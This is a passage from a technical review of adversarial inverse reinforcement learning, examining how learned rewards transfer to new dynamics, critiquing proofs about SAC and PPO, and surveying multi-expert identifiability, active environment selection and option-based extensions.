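The first independent tests had been more favourable. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used the two transfer tasks to test a variant of AIRL that also rewards the policy for "empowerment", a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. The extra term is meant to keep the policy from overfitting to a few demonstrations. The paper also reran ordinary state-only AIRL, which scored at least as well in both tasks as Fu and colleagues had reported.

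*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had less success with the ant. Its version of AIRL learned to imitate the expert on the original body, but a new policy trained on the learned reward failed when the body changed. In the maze, new policies reached the goal, with high variance. The paper suggests that the exact leg lengths Fu and colleagues chose may have made relearning easier, and notes that settings were not tuned for each environment.

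*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites this result and the 2022 papers on off-policy IRL (OPIRL) and receding-horizon IRL as evidence that AIRL transfers poorly when its policy optimiser is soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC reuses stored transitions many times and adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Fu and colleagues had used TRPO, which collects new data with the current policy for each update.

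However, implementations of AIRL with SAC differ even in how well they imitate the expert. One, with state-only discriminators, reached at most 1% of the expert's return with the hopper, the walker and the ant, and 19% with Half-Cheetah. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports nearly expert-level returns with the hopper, the walker, the swimmer and Half-Cheetah. Its implementation used a million steps of demonstrations and updated the policy several times after each discriminator update, to stop the discriminator from overfitting. If imitation fails, the policy's state frequencies don't match the expert's and g contains the error described above, so a failed transfer test is weak evidence about SAC unless the policy first matched the expert.

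BC-IRL (2023) changes the training objective instead. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes it as adjusting the reward so that a policy trained on that reward matches the demonstrations better. This objective is closer to the test that AIRL's rewards failed in the training maze, because it depends on the behaviour that the reward produces.

### Using PPO in training and SAC in the test environment

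*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that SAC works well for imitation but harms the learned reward. It recommends PPO-AIRL + SAC, which learns the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and then uses SAC to train the new policy in the test environment. Like TRPO, PPO works with fresh data and limits each policy update. The paper compares PPO-AIRL + SAC with the three other ways of assigning PPO and SAC to the two stages, with OPIRL, and with a directly copied policy.

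The experiments cover five changes of environment, with five runs each:

- a maze with its opening on the right to one with its opening on the left
- the right-opening maze to a more complicated maze, "Multi"
- another maze, "Double", to Multi
- the ant to the ant with disabled legs
- the ant to an ant with legs twice as long

The results appear as learning curves, without final scores. PPO-AIRL + SAC does best overall and comes close to SAC trained on the true reward. Both versions that learned the reward with SAC do poorly. Using PPO for both stages also works in the first maze test, but falls behind PPO-AIRL + SAC in the others.

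Further tests used rewards from several points late in training, between 4 and 5 million steps for the maze and between 9 and 10 million for the ant. New policies trained on these rewards performed consistently well, so the result does not depend on one particular stopping point. The paper also reports that the method works with 10,000 or a million steps of demonstrations.

These results are useful in practice, but they don't separate the quality of the reward from how easy it is to optimise. SAC may do better in the test environment because it is the stronger optimiser there. The only policies trained on the true reward used SAC, so there is no PPO score to compare with PPO's result on the learned reward. EPIC distances for the rewards learned with PPO and with SAC would test the main claim more directly.

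*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* had earlier used PPO for both stages and obtained a reward that was useless even in the training maze. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports success in a similar test, also with PPO for both stages, so using PPO is not enough on its own to ensure success. The longer training could explain the difference, as could the reward that each paper carried over.

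### The entropy proof

The theoretical case against SAC is Theorem 1 of *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It starts from an expert who maximises the true reward r(s) without an entropy bonus, so that

Q(s,a) = r(s) + γE[Q(s',a')],

where a' comes from the expert's policy π*. The learner uses SAC, with an entropy bonus of weight α. Its Q-function under the recovered reward r' satisfies

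Q'(s,a) = r'(s) + γE[Q'(s',a') − α log π*(a'|s')].

The theorem assumes that r' produces the expert's policy and that Q' = Q − f(s). Substituting this into the two equations gives

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s')] − f(s) + γα E[log π*(a'|s')].

The last term contains the expert's policy, which depends on the training dynamics. The paper concludes that SAC cannot separate the reward from those dynamics. According to the paper, PPO avoids this problem because it has no entropy term.

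The algebra is correct, but the assumptions are almost never all true at once. An expert without an entropy bonus takes only actions with the highest Q-value, while a soft-optimal learner with finite rewards gives every action a positive probability. They can have the same policy only if all actions in each state are equally good, in which case the soft learner chooses uniformly. If every state also has k actions, the extra term is −γα log k, which is a harmless constant.

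The argument also fails for a deterministic expert. Each action the expert takes has probability 1, so log π* is zero and the extra term vanishes.

Fu and colleagues' proof applies the soft Bellman equations to both expert and learner, so the same entropy term appears on both sides and cancels. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the proof as using the ordinary Bellman equation, so the contrast it draws between the theory and training with SAC is mistaken. The experts in that paper's imitation tests were SAC agents, which also had an entropy bonus.

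PPO inside AIRL also optimises an entropy bonus, because the reward that AIRL gives the policy, f − log π, already includes one.

The proof also uses nothing specific to AIRL, so it should apply to other methods that learn a state-only reward with SAC. Maximum-entropy IRL with a neural-network reward and a related method that matches the expert's distribution of states both used SAC in training. Yet policies retrained on their rewards scored 145.5 and 141.1 with the disabled ant, slightly above the original AIRL score of 130.3.

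### How SAC could still distort the reward

SAC can cause a different problem when it is trained on AIRL's usual reward, f − log π. SAC adds its own entropy bonus, so the total weight on entropy is 1 + α instead of 1. A policy that matches the expert would then gain by becoming more random, so training would not stay at the expert's policy.

In the two-state environment, the agent chooses at each step whether to be in L or R next, and rewards are not discounted. If an expert with a temperature of 1 chooses L 80% of the time, the true reward is log 4, or about 1.39, higher in L than in R. The table gives the point at which neither the policy nor the discriminator would change.

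| Extra entropy weight α | Policy chooses L | Learned reward in L minus reward in R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 78% | 1.51 |
| 1 | 72% | 1.85 |

The discriminator partly compensates for the extra randomness by raising the reward difference. With two states, this changes only the scale of the reward. In a larger environment, the error log(ρ_E/ρ_π) can differ from state to state in a way that depends on the training dynamics. SAC can therefore make the reward depend on those dynamics, though not for the reason given in Theorem 1. Giving SAC only the score f and setting α to 1 avoids the double bonus.

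*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also tried TD3, which reuses old data like SAC but has no entropy bonus and learns a deterministic policy. TD3's returns varied widely across ten runs in the training maze. The paper attributes this to vanishing gradients, but AIRL's discriminator also needs the probability density π(a|s), which a deterministic policy doesn't have. The test therefore cannot show whether SAC's problems come from its entropy bonus or its reuse of old data.

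### The variance argument

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* keeps the recommendation but replaces the entropy proof with an objection to SAC's use of data collected by older policies. The paper says that an optimiser corrects for this by multiplying each update by the ratio of the current policy's probability for the action to the older policy's. This ratio always averages 1, but it varies more as the policies move apart, which makes the updates noisier. The ratio is always 1 for an optimiser that uses only fresh data.

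SAC takes a stored state, action and next state, and then draws the following action from the current policy. Its update needs no correction for how likely the stored action was, because the Q-function evaluates that action whichever policy chose it. PPO does correct for this, using the ratio of the action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that collected the data. It makes several passes over each batch, so its policy has already changed after the first update, and it clips the ratio to limit the effect.

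The derivation also misapplies a formula for the variance of a product. The formula assumes independent quantities, but the ratio and the rest of the update both depend on the same action. Even a correct calculation would show only that training is noisy, which can slow learning or make it unstable but doesn't by itself explain why a reward would contain the training dynamics.

Old data can still cause problems. Training the discriminator on an older policy's actions changes the optimal score, and stored rewards go out of date whenever the discriminator changes, unless the implementation recomputes them. An experiment could separate the effect of old data from that of the entropy weight by varying the data's age while keeping the weight fixed.

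### Which reward the new policy receives

In both papers, the algorithm listing transfers log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π, instead of the reward term g. The listings don't specify whether π is the old policy or the new one. If it is the new one, −log π adds a second entropy bonus on top of SAC's. If it is the old one, the transferred reward is higher for actions that the old policy rarely took.

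With the old policy, this reward is zero on every transition in the training environment once AIRL has converged. In the three-state environment with a stay action, a soft-optimal agent trained on this reward would take actions a and b 26% of the time each, although the expert takes action a 49% of the time and action b 8%.

After a swap of the destinations of a and b, the new agent does move in the right direction, but too far:

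| Action in S after the swap | Trained on true reward | Trained on f − log π, old policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 43% | 31% |
| a, leads to B | 8% | 2% |
| b, leads to A | 49% | 67% |

Good performance in a changed maze would therefore not show that AIRL had recovered the true reward. In the listings, the reward term also takes the action as an input, but the proofs assume that it depends only on state. A test of the theory would need to transfer a state-only g by itself, as Fu and colleagues did.

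### Rewards for language-model reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) applies adversarial IRL to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Its method, Reasoning AIRL (R-AIRL), keeps AIRL's reward formula, log D − log(1 − D), but D is an ordinary classifier of tokens. Because D contains neither the policy's probabilities nor separate terms for reward and shaping, the theorems about g do not apply.

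The classifier's labels differ from AIRL's too. Positive examples include the expert's texts and any text by the policy that reaches the same final answer. Negative examples are the policy's other texts and expert texts with inserted errors. Fanconi and colleagues chose these labels so that the classifier would not simply learn the expert's style. Labelling by final answer means the demonstrations also serve as an answer key, even though the method uses no separate program to check answers.

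They tested three language models on school mathematics, general science and medical questions. The best version of R-AIRL outperformed ordinary training on the expert's texts in 7 of 9 cases. Rewarding every token was less reliable than rewarding only the end. On the mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 85.8% correctly with rewards only at the end, 70.1% after ordinary training on the expert's texts, and 38.4% with rewards at every token. In some runs the learned reward rose without any lasting gain in correct answers.

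Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether the rewards transfer. They took 16 answers from a model trained on the expert's texts and used a reward learned with another language model to pick the best. This beat a random choice in all 18 combinations of datasets and reward models, 12 of which tested the reward on a different dataset from the one it was learned on. The gains on a new dataset reached 13.0 percentage points.

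This is a weaker test than Fu and colleagues' because the reward only has to rank answers that an existing model produces. A policy trained on the reward can learn to produce unusual answers that the classifier wrongly scores highly, much as a new policy in the maze enters states where g is wrong. The test also differs from theirs in keeping the dynamics the same, because new questions change only the starting text and each action still adds a token to it.

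*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a reasoning model and a critic together. The critic learns to distinguish the model's answers from an expert's, and this learned reward is used to improve the model's answers. The paper contrasts this with earlier work by Sun and van der Schaar, who used a classifier trained by IRL to select the best of several answers. Neither method trains a new policy on a fixed reward after the dynamics change, which is the kind of transfer AIRL was designed for.

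## Learning rewards from several environments

AIRL's reward term depends only on state because demonstrations from a single environment leave one unknown value per state. The term therefore can't represent penalties that depend on the action, such as a penalty for using fuel. An observer who has watched the same expert under two different dynamics or discount factors can often recover those penalties too.

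The two-state environment with states L and R shows why. Suppose again that γ = 0.9 and that the agent stays or moves with equal probability. By Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues, each value of d = v(R) − v(L) gives a different reward that fits this behaviour. Now suppose the observer also watches an expert with the same reward but γ = 0.5. This expert's log-odds of choosing R over L as its next state are (0.5 − 0.9)d, so it chooses R 50% of the time if d = 0 and 40% of the time if d = 1. The observer can therefore work out d from the second policy, and with it the whole reward up to a constant. This works because a penalty for moving to R can offset the discounted advantage of being there at one discount factor, but not at both.

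### Value-distinguishing environments

Cao and colleagues treat the general case. Two experts share a reward r(s,a) and a temperature of 1, but one has dynamics T and discount factor γ and the other has T̃ and γ̃. Each policy gives the reward up to an unknown value function. Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives, for every state and action,

log π(a|s) − log π̃(a|s) = γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) v(s') − v(s) − γ̃ Σ_s' T̃(s'|s,a) ṽ(s') + ṽ(s).

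(The paper prints v instead of ṽ in the sum over T̃.) The left side is known, and the unknowns are the two value functions. As in any linear system, two solutions can differ only by functions w and w̃ that solve the same equations with zero on the left:

w(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) w(s') = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_s' T̃(s'|s,a) w̃(s').

Suitable constants w and w̃ always solve this equation. Cao and colleagues call the two environments "value-distinguishing" if every solution has at least one of w and w̃ constant, which forces the other to be constant too. Their Theorem 2 states that the policies of two experts, one in each such environment, determine the reward up to a constant if a single reward explains both policies.

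That exception can be used to test whether the two experts share a reward and both act soft-optimally. With 16 states and 4 actions there are 64 equations, at most 31 of which can independently restrict the 32 unknowns. The other 33 hold only if both conditions are met.

### The rank test

The definition refers to all possible pairs of functions, so it is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. They build a matrix with one row for each state and action and two columns for each state. The rows for action a are

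[ I − γT_a , I − γ̃T̃_a ],

where T_a and T̃_a are the transition matrices for that action. The two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. A third expert adds |S| columns and another set of rows, and the required rank becomes 3|S| − 1.

If only the discount factor differs, the test reduces to a familiar one. Subtracting the equation for an action a₀ from the equation for a leaves

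Σ_s' [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a₀)] u(s') = 0, with u = γw − γ̃w̃.

The same equation determines whether a state-only reward can be identified from one expert. With a second discount factor, an action-dependent reward can therefore be recovered in exactly the environments where one discount factor is enough for a state-only reward.

A change in the dynamics can provide less information about the reward than it appears to. In the three-state environment with a stay action in S, the rank has to be 5. The table compares two choices for the second expert.

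| Second expert | Rank | State-action reward identified |
|---|---|---|
| Same dynamics, different discount factor | 5 | yes |
| Destinations of a and b swapped, same discount factor | 4 | no |

Observing the expert after the swap shows that it values visiting A, not action a itself. But with γ = 0.9, an observer still can't rule out an extra reward of 1 for taking a or b, 0.1 for staying in S, and −0.9 for returning from A or B, because these changes cancel out in both environments. If action a then breaks and leaves the agent in S while b leads to A, an agent trained on the altered reward takes a forever, collecting the extra 1 each time but no true reward. Observing a third expert in the environment where action a is broken would have ruled out the altered reward.

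A weaker condition is enough for an engineer who needs the reward in only one test environment. By Theorem 11 of Rolland and colleagues, every reward that fits the first two experts gives an optimal policy in a third environment if and only if adding an expert there would raise the rank by exactly |S|, which means that expert would reveal nothing new about the reward. The swapped pair meets this condition for any environment that changes only the probabilities of reaching A or B from a and b, but not for the environment where a breaks.

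This weaker requirement matters because full identification is sometimes impossible. If part of the state changes by itself, like the weather, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward (Corollary 6). Adding any function of the weather to the reward does not change the behaviour of an agent that cannot influence the weather, so the ambiguity is harmless unless the agent can influence the weather in the test environment. In a 400-state grid with random wind, Rolland and colleagues found that four experts, each facing a different wind distribution, were enough to train an optimal policy for other wind distributions, although the reward was never identified.

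Restricting the form of the reward can also make it identifiable. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the unknowns are the two value functions and the d weights. Rolland and colleagues add rows that set the reward equal to this sum, and a rank of 2|S| + d − 1 then identifies the reward up to an additive constant. If no combination of the features is constant and the rank is 2|S| + d, the constant is determined too. Their example is a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. Without features, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. With three features taken from the firm's accounts, the rank was 803, which identified the reward exactly.

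All these results assume that the observer knows both policies exactly. Rolland and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated dynamics. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the rank condition holds for the true dynamics whenever the condition's matrix, built from the estimates, has a second-smallest singular value above ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. With 5 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is 0.028.

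### Letting the observer design the environments

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) had already treated the choice of environment as an experiment. It assumes that the true reward depends only on state, that the agent has no entropy bonus, and that the observer sees the agent's full policy in every environment. If the observer can set the dynamics freely, about log(|S|/ε) experiments are enough to find each state's reward to within ε, where |S| is the number of states. Rewards are scaled so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, because behaviour cannot reveal the scale without an entropy bonus.

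The procedure starts with a knockout tournament. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent stay in its current state or move to the other one in the pair, which shows which it prefers. One experiment can test all the pairs, so each experiment eliminates half the candidates for best state. A similar tournament finds the worst state. In every other state, the observer then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. A binary search over α finds the point where the agent is indifferent, and the reward of that state is 1 − α. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, this takes about 27 experiments.

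Few observers have such freedom, so Amin and Singh also consider a fixed list of possible environments. Their greedy rule picks the one that is guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of compatible rewards. After about 4.6n experiments, the volume eliminated falls short of what the best strategy guarantees with n experiments by at most 1% of the total volume. They tested the approach on mazes with 100 cells, where the observer could place the walls. The agent's reward was 10 in one cell, 1 in five others and 0 elsewhere. Even with the most favourable single maze and settings, ordinary IRL misjudged the reward of at least one cell by more than 5.

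### How far apart the environments have to be

Passing the rank test is not enough when the policies are estimated. In the earlier example from *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, both experts are nearly optimal for a wrong reward, which is the true one with its sign reversed. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment the actions have no effect, and in the second a single action in state 0 raises the probability of staying there by β. With β = 0.01, the expert takes that action 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under the reversed one. An observer would need roughly 50,000 visits to state 0 for this difference to reach two standard errors.

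The reported loss of 4.81 comes from a test environment where the agent can never leave state 1 and, in state 0, can either stay or move to state 1. (The paper's formula for this environment has the wrong state.) In state 0, an agent with the true reward moves to state 1 on 79% of its steps, and an agent with the reversed reward does so on 4%. The second agent loses 9.6 when it starts in state 0 and nothing when it starts in state 1, for an average of 4.81.

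The paper replaces the yes-or-no test with the angle between two subspaces, one for each environment. Each subspace contains the changes to the reward that leave the expert's policy unchanged in that environment, and it has one dimension per state. The two subspaces always share the constant rewards, and if they share nothing else, the reward is identified up to a constant. Estimation error turns each set of compatible rewards into a band around such a subspace. If the two bands cross at a wide angle, they overlap in a small region. If they are nearly parallel, the overlap is long, so the learned reward can lie in both bands and still be far from the true one.

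Principal angles measure this. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions at right angles to those already chosen. The first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constants, so the risk depends on the second, θ₂. If the learned reward is within e of fitting each expert, it is within e/sin(θ₂/2) of the true reward, up to an added constant.

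The same geometry applies when the discount factor changes. In the two-state example, the first expert has γ = 0.9, and the table shows the results for different values of the second expert's γ. The last column assumes that the first policy is known exactly and that the second policy's log-odds are off by 0.05.

| Second discount factor | θ₂ | 1/sin(θ₂/2) | Error in d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.4° | 7 | 0.125 |
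| 0.8 | 3.3° | 34 | 0.5 |
| 0.89 | 0.3° | 360 | 5 |

All three pairs pass the rank test, but the last would be useless in practice.

Theorem 3.10 turns the angle into a bound on performance. Suppose each of two experts falls short of optimal by at most ε̂ under the learned reward. A policy trained on that reward, under any dynamics whatever, then falls short under the true reward by at most

ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)].

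The constants η and σ relate losses to distances between rewards. For each expert, a loss of ε̂ means that the learned reward is at most √(2ε̂/σ) from the true reward. The angle increases this bound. A reward at distance x from the true one leads to a loss of at most x²/(2η) in the new environment.

The bound is far too loose to use as a guarantee. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, a temperature of 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the paper's formula for 1/(ησ) exceeds 10^16. Replacing the usual entropy with Tsallis entropy, another measure of randomness, lowers it to about 10^10. These are worst-case constants, and the paper leaves open whether they can be improved. The bound's dependence on the angle θ₂ does seem useful. In a grid where two experts faced wind from different directions, stronger wind widened θ₂, and the learned reward then transferred better both to a third wind direction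 and to a grid with permuted actions.

A single expert can be enough if the test environment is close to the training environment. Theorem 3.11 bounds the loss by a term for estimation error plus one proportional to D² sin²θ_max, where D is the largest distance between two allowed rewards and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the two environments. Here a small angle helps because a change to the reward that is invisible in one environment is nearly invisible in the other. Skalse and Abate found that the ambiguity can be as harmful as possible after even a tiny change in the dynamics. The two results are compatible because theirs allows rewards that depend on the next state and have no limit on their size, while Theorem 3.11 excludes both.

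How quickly ε̂ shrinks with more demonstrations depends on the estimator. The algorithm in the same paper requires a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε̂². For rewards that are linear in known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour later proved that the error shrinks at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. At that rate, ten times as many demonstrations reduce the error about tenfold, compared with about threefold for the earlier algorithm.

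### Choosing where to ask for the next demonstration

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on this rate. In each round, the learner selects the environment for the expert's next demonstration from a fixed list. The learner is given the dynamics of each environment, the features in which the reward is linear, and the expert's temperature. Episodes have a fixed length, so the expert's known deadline can also help identify the reward.

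For each environment, the learner computes a matrix that measures how much each change in the reward's weights would alter the optimal policy there. If a change would not alter the policy, demonstrations in that environment cannot reveal it. The sum of these matrices over past rounds shows which parts of the reward the demonstrations have already determined. After a warm-up that visits each environment in turn, the learner always picks the one that offers the most information relative to this sum.

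After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the loss in the worst environment on the list is of order

d_* d_U / (nm),

ignoring logarithms, where d_U is the number of independent directions of the reward that the listed environments can reveal together and d_* is an effective dimension that also reflects noise. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. For an environment outside the list there is a second term, which covers directions that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

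In the main experiment, Villin and colleagues used environments with 20 states and 5 actions and a reward with a separate weight for every state and action. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a list of 10 environments and was then tested on 1,000 new ones. The table shows each method's largest loss on the new environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "even" lists, all pairs of environments differed by similar amounts, while in the "uneven" lists, some pairs differed much more than others.

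| Method | Even list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

IRL in one environment did worse than copying the expert's actions. This fits the theory, since its reward could depend on more than the state. On the even lists, most of the improvement came from seeing several environments, and the order of visits hardly mattered. On the uneven lists, actively choosing which environment to visit next reduced the loss by about a third compared with visiting them in turn.

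The theory does not explain this advantage. Its bound is better for active choice than for taking turns only when environments outnumber identifiable directions, but this experiment used 10 environments and a reward with 100 weights, most of which can be identified from demonstrations. The version without a warm-up did best, even though the guarantee requires one. Villin and colleagues suggest that their warm-up is too cautious.

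A test with 100 random mazes gave a larger gain. Without a warm-up, 20 actively chosen demonstrations did as well as 100 taken in turn. The learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. An expert that wanders at random in such a maze shows that all the cells it can reach are equally rewarding, which a successful run to the goal doesn't show.

### When the expert has been seen in only one environment

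Many applications provide only one set of demonstrations. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve the ambiguity in the reward by choosing a policy μ and assuming that the average reward of its actions is known in every state. This assumption makes the reward unique. It generalises the economists' anchor action, whose reward is known in advance.

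The result is correct only if the reward assumed for the anchor action is correct. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, suppose the anchor action is staying and someone overstates the reward for staying in R by 0.1. The compatible reward then overstates the reward for moving from R to L by 1 and understates the reward for moving from L to R by 0.9. No demonstrations in that environment can reveal the mistake.

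Hao and colleagues focus mainly on statistical error. They assume recorded transitions from both the training and the test environment, but no chance to interact with either. The obvious method estimates the reward from the training data, freezes it and then uses it to plan in the test environment, so any error in the estimated reward carries over into planning.

The coupled method solves the equations for both environments as a single minimax problem. It uses one function to represent the reward on the training side, one soft Q-function for the test environment, and two multiplier functions that penalise violations of the corresponding Bellman equations. Because the equations are solved jointly, the training-side multiplier also depends on how an error there would affect the test environment. At the solution, this feedback cancels the direct effect of a small training-side error, leaving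 only a second-order effect. For example, an error of 0.1 contributes on the order of 0.01 instead of 0.1.

With unlimited data, both methods give the same answer. With limited data, both are still subject to sampling error in the transitions of each environment. Hao and colleagues report that experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment agree with this comparison. But the coupled method needs training data that cover the states and actions the new policy will use. In Fu and colleagues' maze, the new agent needs a route that the expert never took, so the data would not cover it.

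Another option is to accept the ambiguity and average over the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) do this in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, where the centroid is the average of the set. Villin and colleagues cite the paper among methods that choose a reward robust to this ambiguity. The return of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so the policy that is optimal for the average reward also has the highest average return over all the rewards in the set.

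Suppose an expert without an entropy bonus chooses x over y, and both rewards lie between 0 and 1. Averaging uniformly over the reward pairs consistent with this choice gives 2/3 for x and 1/3 for y. If x now succeeds only with probability p and otherwise gives no reward, an agent that plans with these averages chooses x whenever p is above ½. This rule is sensible given the uncertainty, but at p = 0.6 it makes the wrong choice if y's true reward is 90% of x's.

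By Theorem 1, every reward compatible with an entropy-regularised expert is log π plus terms linear in v. If the set of compatible rewards is symmetric in v and −v, these terms average to zero and the centroid is log π, which transfers no better than a copy of the policy. The benefit of a centroid therefore depends on the limits the designer places on the reward itself.

### Combining these methods with AIRL

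The results on several experts suggest a direct extension of AIRL. One could train a discriminator and a policy in each environment i, with a shared reward term that may depend on the action and a separate shaping term for each environment:

f_i(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + γ_i h_i(s') − h_i(s).

Under deterministic dynamics, each f_i equals the log of that expert's policy at convergence. Subtracting the equations for two environments eliminates g and leaves the linear system of Cao and colleagues, with h_i in place of the value functions. The rank test of Rolland and colleagues therefore shows in advance whether g can be recovered up to a constant, and θ₂ indicates how sensitive the recovered g will be to errors in the discriminators. If transitions are random, h_i would have to be averaged over next states, as in Model-Enhanced IRL.

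The estimation methods replace the discriminator instead. The multi-expert algorithm in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* repeatedly trains a policy for each environment and raises the reward of state-action pairs that the experts visit more often than these policies do. Villin and colleagues minimise a loss of the same kind. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that GAIL is also based on this min-max formulation, so these methods are closely related to adversarial imitation. However, they use no classifier and need a nearly optimal policy at each step. The method of Hao and colleagues is less closely related, since it trains on recorded data and never runs a policy.

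The rule for choosing environments is easier to separate from its estimator. It requires a reward that is linear in known features and a way to sample from the corresponding optimal policies. AIRL with a linear g(s) would approximately provide both, but the guarantees of Villin and colleagues would not apply. For larger problems, Villin and colleagues propose learning the features with a neural network and applying the rule to its last layer.

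## Extensions to temporally extended actions and to several agents

AIRL's shaping term can fit an expert's advantage because the same value function appears twice in the advantage, once for the next state and once for the current one. Theorem C.1 relies on this match. Two extensions of AIRL keep the split into g and h but apply it to problems where the two terms can use different value functions. One extension covers an agent that commits to a course of action lasting several steps, and the other covers several agents acting at once.

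### Options

An option ω is a course of action that an agent follows until it ends, such as walking to the next door. It consists of a set of states where the agent can start it, a policy π_ω(a|s) that selects actions while it runs, and a probability β_ω(s) that it ends when the agent arrives in state s. When one option ends, a higher-level policy π_Ω(ω|s) chooses the next.

Henderson, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *OptionGAN*, had already used adversarial training to learn a reward and a policy for each option. Venuto and colleagues (2020), in *oIRL*, add AIRL's split. Let Q(s,ω) be the value of running option ω from state s, and let V_Ω(s) be the average of these values over the choices of π_Ω. Each option has its own discriminator, D_ω = exp f_ω / (exp f_ω + π_ω(a|s)), with the score

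f_ω(s,a,s') = g_ω(s) + γV_Ω(s') − V_Ω(s).

oIRL uses its own policy over options to estimate which option the expert was following, so the demonstrations don't have to show it. The loss for each transition also includes the discounted loss for the next transition, under the same option if that option continues and under a newly chosen option if it ends.

Theorem 1 of the oIRL paper states that each g_ω equals that option's true reward r_ω(s) plus a constant c_ω. It makes the same assumptions as Theorem C.1, including deterministic dynamics and linked states. The proof sets the option's advantage equal to r_ω(s) + γV_Ω(s') − V_Ω(s) and then applies the same lemma.

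However, this formula does not follow from the paper's own definitions. On arrival in s', the option may continue or end, so the next state is worth

U_ω(s') = (1 − β_ω(s')) Q(s',ω) + β_ω(s') V_Ω(s').

The option's action probabilities must also sum to 1, which requires subtracting the value of that option, not the average over options. If Q includes the entropy bonus for the option's actions, a soft-optimal option therefore satisfies

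log π_ω(a|s) = r_ω(s) + γU_ω(s') − Q(s,ω).

Suppose each option has its own shaping function h_ω, and the transitions made under that option link all states. The lemma then gives h_ω = U_ω plus a constant, and substituting this into the score gives

g_ω(s) = r_ω(s) + β_ω(s) [V_Ω(s) − Q(s,ω)] + constant.

The learned reward is correct where the option never ends. Elsewhere it also includes the gain from switching options, multiplied by the probability that the option ends. For example, if an option always ends in a doorway, where continuing it would be worth 3 and choosing again is worth 5, the learned reward there is 2 too high. Both values depend on the training dynamics, so the reward is again entangled with them. If all options share one shaping function, as in the formula for f_ω, the score generally can't fit the expert.

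The separate constants can also cause harm. Unlike a single constant added to every reward, they change which option looks best. Suppose γ = 0.9 and two equally good options each last ten steps. If the reward for one option is 0.5 too high at every step, its discounted return appears 3.3 higher, and a soft-optimal agent chooses it 96% of the time instead of 50%. A shared shaping function would make the constants equal, but it generally cannot fit.

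The convergence analysis underestimates this error. It bounds the error in the option values by roughly the largest c_ω, but an error of c at every step adds up to c/(1 − γ), which is 100 times c at the paper's discount factor of 0.99.

The recovery theorem therefore only partly extends to options. It holds for options that never end, each of which is an ordinary decision process, and for cases where ending an option does not change the value.

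### Transfer tests with options

Venuto and colleagues tested transfer by training a policy in one environment and running it unchanged in another. The table gives mean scores over 100 runs for the ant tasks and 10 runs for the two grid mazes. "Big" ants have legs twice as long as in training, and "amputated" ants have one shortened leg. The last column gives scores for PPO trained on the true reward.

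| Test environment | AIRL | oIRL, 2 options | oIRL, 4 options | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big ant, running | −11.6 | 4.7 | −1.7 | 142.9 |
| Amputated ant, running | 134.3 | 122.6 | 167.1 | 335.4 |
| Grid maze with moved gap in lava | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Grid maze with changed barrier | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Big ant, maze | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Amputated ant, maze | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
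| Big ant, pushing a block | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Amputated ant, pushing a block | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.86 |

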